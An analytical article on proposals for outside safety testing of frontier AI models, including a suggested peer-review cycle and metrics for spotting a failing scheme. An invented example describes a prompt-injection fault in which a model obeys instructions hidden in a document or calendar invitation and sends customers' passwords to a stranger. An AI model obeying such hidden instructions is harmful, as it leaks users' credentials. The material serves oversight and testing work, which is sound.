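In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would write tests for AI models and run those for national security dangers with federal agencies and the national laboratories, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release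 a model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises it. The proposed body would have comparable power only after its tests became compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman also favoured outside testing and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous models.

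Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the most detailed account, summarising reporting by The Information. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. In September its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself.

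On 9 November several governments and AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which they say they are committed to early warning systems. But the detailed passage in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) only recognises "the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a mechanism for this would help. The developers make a firmer promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but the text does not specify when they would have to shut a model down.

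| | Who reviews | When | What becomes public | If a company ignores a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's mutual testing | Rival developers | One or two weeks before release | Not specified | The government may act |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Up to 30 days before release | Developers' own model cards | Nothing binding at first; later, no US release |
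| Standards Authority | Outside testers, perhaps the Authority too | Before release, with incident reports at any time | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris call | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | Not specified | Evaluation findings that are not sensitive | No penalty |

Only Musk's plan would have rivals test one another's models. Under the other plans, rivals might write the rules or receive a warning, but someone else would do the testing.

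The Paris call also lacks some of the most important participants. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. xAI is not on the published lists of signatories either. Those lists differ, with six governments and ten companies in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and nine of each in the Dutch government's list. The call is open to new signatories, which would explain the extra governments but not why one company, Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. In December Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles for responsible AI development, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

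### Whether the Standards Authority has launched

The Authority still seems to be a plan. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of 5 December, none of the three seems to have announced a launch, so any claim that the Authority is already operating would need confirmation from one of them.

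The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, The Information reported at the time in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's July essay, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly opposed it, 李 reports. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. That removed the compulsion that makes the FINRA model work. A developer could leave the Authority and go on releasing models, whereas a broker cannot simply leave FINRA and carry on trading with the public.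 Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

### Objections to a permanent scheme

Critics of self-regulation worry that the leading companies will write rules for everyone else. The Authority would decide which models need an evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that this would keep out competitors, particularly developers of open models. To address this concern in his own proposal, Hassabis would include independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, and exempt start-ups and universities while their models were below the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that the exemption avoids the charge of holding back smaller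 competitors, but it does so only in part, because a start-up would come under the rules as soon as it began to compete with the companies that helped write them. Separating rule-writing from the search for faults would answer more of the objection.

Rivals may also go easy on each other. Musk argues that companies now review their own safety work, and that competitors would be far more likely to find problems. That is probably true of the first review, when neither company knows how harshly the other will treat it. In later reviews, a rotation would help. If Anthropic reviews OpenAI, OpenAI reviews Google and Google reviews Anthropic, no company can directly reward its own reviewer for leniency. All three could still become lenient over time, so someone has to count the faults the reviewers find.

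A third objection is that some companies would be left out. The Authority's planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in the first round of evaluations, though they might include them later if their models became stronger. Hassabis's rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. But ITPro points out that the only reason he gives foreign developers to comply is access to the American market, and that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries. Market access is also a weak incentive for developers of open-weight models, since Americans could still download the models from abroad.

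Excluded developers can still receive criticism. Once an open-weight model is public, a rival can test it without permission and send its maker the results. But nobody can recall the weights if the fault is serious, so an open-weight developer has more to gain from a review before release than a company that can correct its model afterwards. Musk was right to want Chinese companies in the scheme, but American developers would fear that those companies would use their access to distill American models. A Chinese developer could instead submit its own model for review without testing anyone else's.

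The Authority might also repeat work that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Some of the Authority's planners replied that the center may lack the resources to test increasingly complicated models, but in September they had not agreed how to divide the work. One sensible division would follow the center's existing priorities. Government testers would continue to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, where they can use classified information, and rival developers would concentrate on problems such as deception, sycophancy and agents that exceed their instructions. Some overlap would still be useful, because a second team can catch a mistake in the first team's test.

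### A workable cycle

The steps below are a synthesis of these proposals and of what helped or failed in earlier reviews. No developer has adopted them.

1. The companies agree on the scope in writing, including the models, the dangers, the access and the rules for publication. At least one model must be unreleased. A neutral body may add a danger that the companies left out.
2. The reviewed company gives the neutral body a sealed list of the faults it already knows about. The reviewer then runs its tests.
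3. The reviewer sends its findings privately, with the transcripts, the settings and the number of attempts. It rates each finding on a scale that both companies accepted beforehand.
4. The reviewed company answers every serious finding in writing within seven days. It may promise a repair, dispute the finding or decide to live with the risk, but it has to give its reasons.
5. The reviewer retests each repair with the original prompts, and with new ones that the company has not seen.
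6. If a serious finding fails the retest, or the companies still disagree about it, the reviewer must tell the neutral body. The body checks the evidence and, if it agrees that the danger remains, informs the government.
7. The neutral body publishes a summary that gives the number of serious findings, the company's answers and any findings still open. It leaves out details that would help an attacker.

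The sixth step is compulsory so that a reviewer cannot drop a serious finding as a favour. Because of competition law, each company still decides alone when to release its model.

The Standards Authority could act as the neutral body if its staff were independent and its members had no control over individual cases. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both advisers know the subject well, but Christiano would have to recuse himself from a dispute about an OpenAI model, and Barnes from one about METR's work. Hassabis expected the industry to fund the body he proposed. A fixed annual levy would be safer than a fee for each review, because a company could not then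 threaten to switch to another reviewer.

### One finding from test to publication

In this invented example, Developer B reviews a model that Developer A plans to release on 31 March 2027.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | A and B agree on the scope |
| 1 March | A hands over its sealed list, and B starts testing |
| 10 March | B reports a serious fault. While doing office work, the model obeyed an instruction hidden in a document and sent customers' passwords to a stranger in 12 of 40 runs |
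| 17 March | A replies that it reproduced the fault in 9 of 40 runs and will repair it. The fault was not on A's list |
| 25 March | B retests the repaired model. Instructions hidden in documents no longer work, but one hidden in a calendar invitation works in 6 of 40 runs. A wants to release the model anyway, so B tells the neutral body |
| 30 March | The neutral body agrees that the danger remains and informs the government. A decides to postpone the release |
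| 9 April | B tries ten versions of the attack on a second repair, 20 times each. All 200 runs fail |
| 14 April | A releases the model |
| 14 May | The neutral body publishes its summary |

The new prompts made the difference on 25 March. If B had repeated only its original test, it would have declared the fault fixed.

The final retest is encouraging but limited. At 95% confidence, the attack's success rate is below 1.5% if the 200 runs were independent, but only below about 26% if they amounted to ten trials, one for each version. The summary should therefore describe the fault as fixed for the attacks that B tried.

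Musk's shorter window would have left too little time for the same review. If B had received the model two weeks before release, on 17 March, and worked at the same speed, it would have reported the fault on 26 March. A's seven days to answer would have ended on 2 April, two days after the release.

The record would also help show whether the review caused the repair. A's sealed list shows that A did not know about the fault on 1 March, and A's reply shows that it began the repair after B's report. A might still have found the fault on its own before the release, but the record is much better evidence than OpenAI or Anthropic published in 2025.

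Nothing in the cycle could have forced A to wait. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix deficiencies. A voluntary scheme can supply the first three, but making the duty enforceable probably requires a law. Without one, the neutral body would have to rely on A's fear of publicity, lawsuits and the government's response.

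### How to tell that a scheme is failing

Companies in a peer review scheme can hold meetings and publish summaries for years without making any model safer. The table lists the warning signs, what to count to detect them, and how a company could make the figures look better than they should.

| Sign of failure | What to count | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies offer only old models | Share of reviewed models that are unreleased; age of the rest | Submit a minor new model and hold back the strongest |
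| Nobody disputes a finding | Share of findings disputed; how often each side turns out to be right | Argue about trivial findings |
| Nobody retests | Share of serious findings retested; share of repairs that fail | Ask the reviewer to use only the original prompts |
| Reports have no consequences | Share of serious findings fixed before release; median time to fix; releases with a serious finding open | Persuade the reviewer to rate a serious finding as minor |
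| Reviewers find only what the company knew | Share of findings missing from the sealed list | Fill the list with guesses |

It is a bad sign if the reviewed company never disputes a finding, because even honest testers make mistakes, as OpenAI did in 2025 when its automatic grader made errors. The reviewer may be reporting only faults that the company is happy to admit.

The median time to fix is misleading if it leaves out findings that are still open. Suppose a review produces ten serious findings. The company fixes six of them, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 days, and the other four are still open after 90 days. The median for the six repairs is 11 days, but the median for all ten findings is 25 days, because the four open ones will each take more than 90. A company that reported only its completed repairs would look more than twice as fast, and it could improve its figure by abandoning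 difficult findings.

The sealed list also gives a rough measure of how thorough the reviewer was. If a company listed 20 known faults and the reviewer found five of them, the reviewer caught a quarter of the faults on the list. Suppose it also found three that were not on the list. If it caught a quarter of those too, there were about 12 in all, and nine are still undiscovered:

3 ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 12

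The true number is probably higher, because faults that the company's own staff missed are likely to be harder for a rival to find too. A reviewer that finds very few of the listed faults may be careless or lenient, and the neutral body should ask which.

None of these counts shows what the company would have done without the review, but a small experiment could. The reviewer would send its minor findings to the neutral body, which would pass on a random half at once and hold the other half for 30 days. If, during those 30 days, the company fixed 60% of the findings it had received and 20% of those it had not, the review would have raised the share fixed by roughly 40 percentage points. A gap that large could easily be luck with ten findings in each group, but almost certainly not with fifty. The neutral body should never hold back a serious finding for the experiment.
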